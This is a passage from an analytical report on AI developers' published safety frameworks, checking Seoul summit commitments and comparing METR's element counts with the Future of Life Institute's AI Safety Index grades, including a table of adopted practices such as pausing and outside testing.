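These figures also allow a rough check on the Seoul promises. Ten of the 16 original signatories are on METR's list. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). Frameworks were due by the French summit in February 2025, so more than a third of the original signatories had missed the deadline by at least ten months. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

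Publishing a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and to check. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has broken the more important promise to hold back models that are too dangerous, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models.

The index also shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a joint pause, but no company offered to pause first.

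| Practice | Adoption | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models, protection of weights | Widespread | In 12 and 11 of 12 frameworks |
| Capability thresholds | Widespread, mostly without numbers | In 9 of 12 frameworks |
| Outside testing | Partial | Common at the leading companies, but with loose conditions |
| Checks before internal deployment | Partial | In the three leading frameworks, for some risks |
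| Incident response | Partial | Companies publish outlines, and new laws require reports |
| Pausing alone | Weakened | Four leading companies have retreated |
| Outside compliance reviews | Almost absent | Anthropic and G42 promised them, but no results seem to be public |
| Numerical risk thresholds | Almost absent | Companies rely on capability thresholds |
| Binding joint pauses | Absent | Endorsements with conditions, but no agreement |

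### How the graders' criteria affect the result

METR records whether a framework contains certain elements, and it found all nine it looked for at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute asks seven experts how good a company's practices are, and they graded the same four companies' safety frameworks B-, C+, C and C-, respectively. The experts had evidence up to 3 June 2026, including Anthropic's retreat on pausing, but their grades differ from METR's results mainly because they were judging quality rather than presence. An element can be present but vague, and the experts complained of missing numbers, weak audits and unclear authority to stop a release.

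xAI received a D for its published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but still received a D-, because the graders gave them some credit for Chinese regulation. Both companies' grades therefore overstate their voluntary practice.

The overall grades are even less suitable for judging the practices GovAI studied. They cover military use, watermarking and whistleblower protection. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Another is whether it engaged with the institute's survey, which asked about subjects including outside testing, internal deployment and safety frameworks. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall grades. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders evidence they would otherwise lack.

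Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the six areas count equally and all seven experts grade each one, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had three experts each raised one grade by a single step. The grades help measure whether companies have adopted GovAI's research, but one of the seven experts, Robert Trager, also works at GovAI, so the panel is not fully independent. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether his differed from the others.
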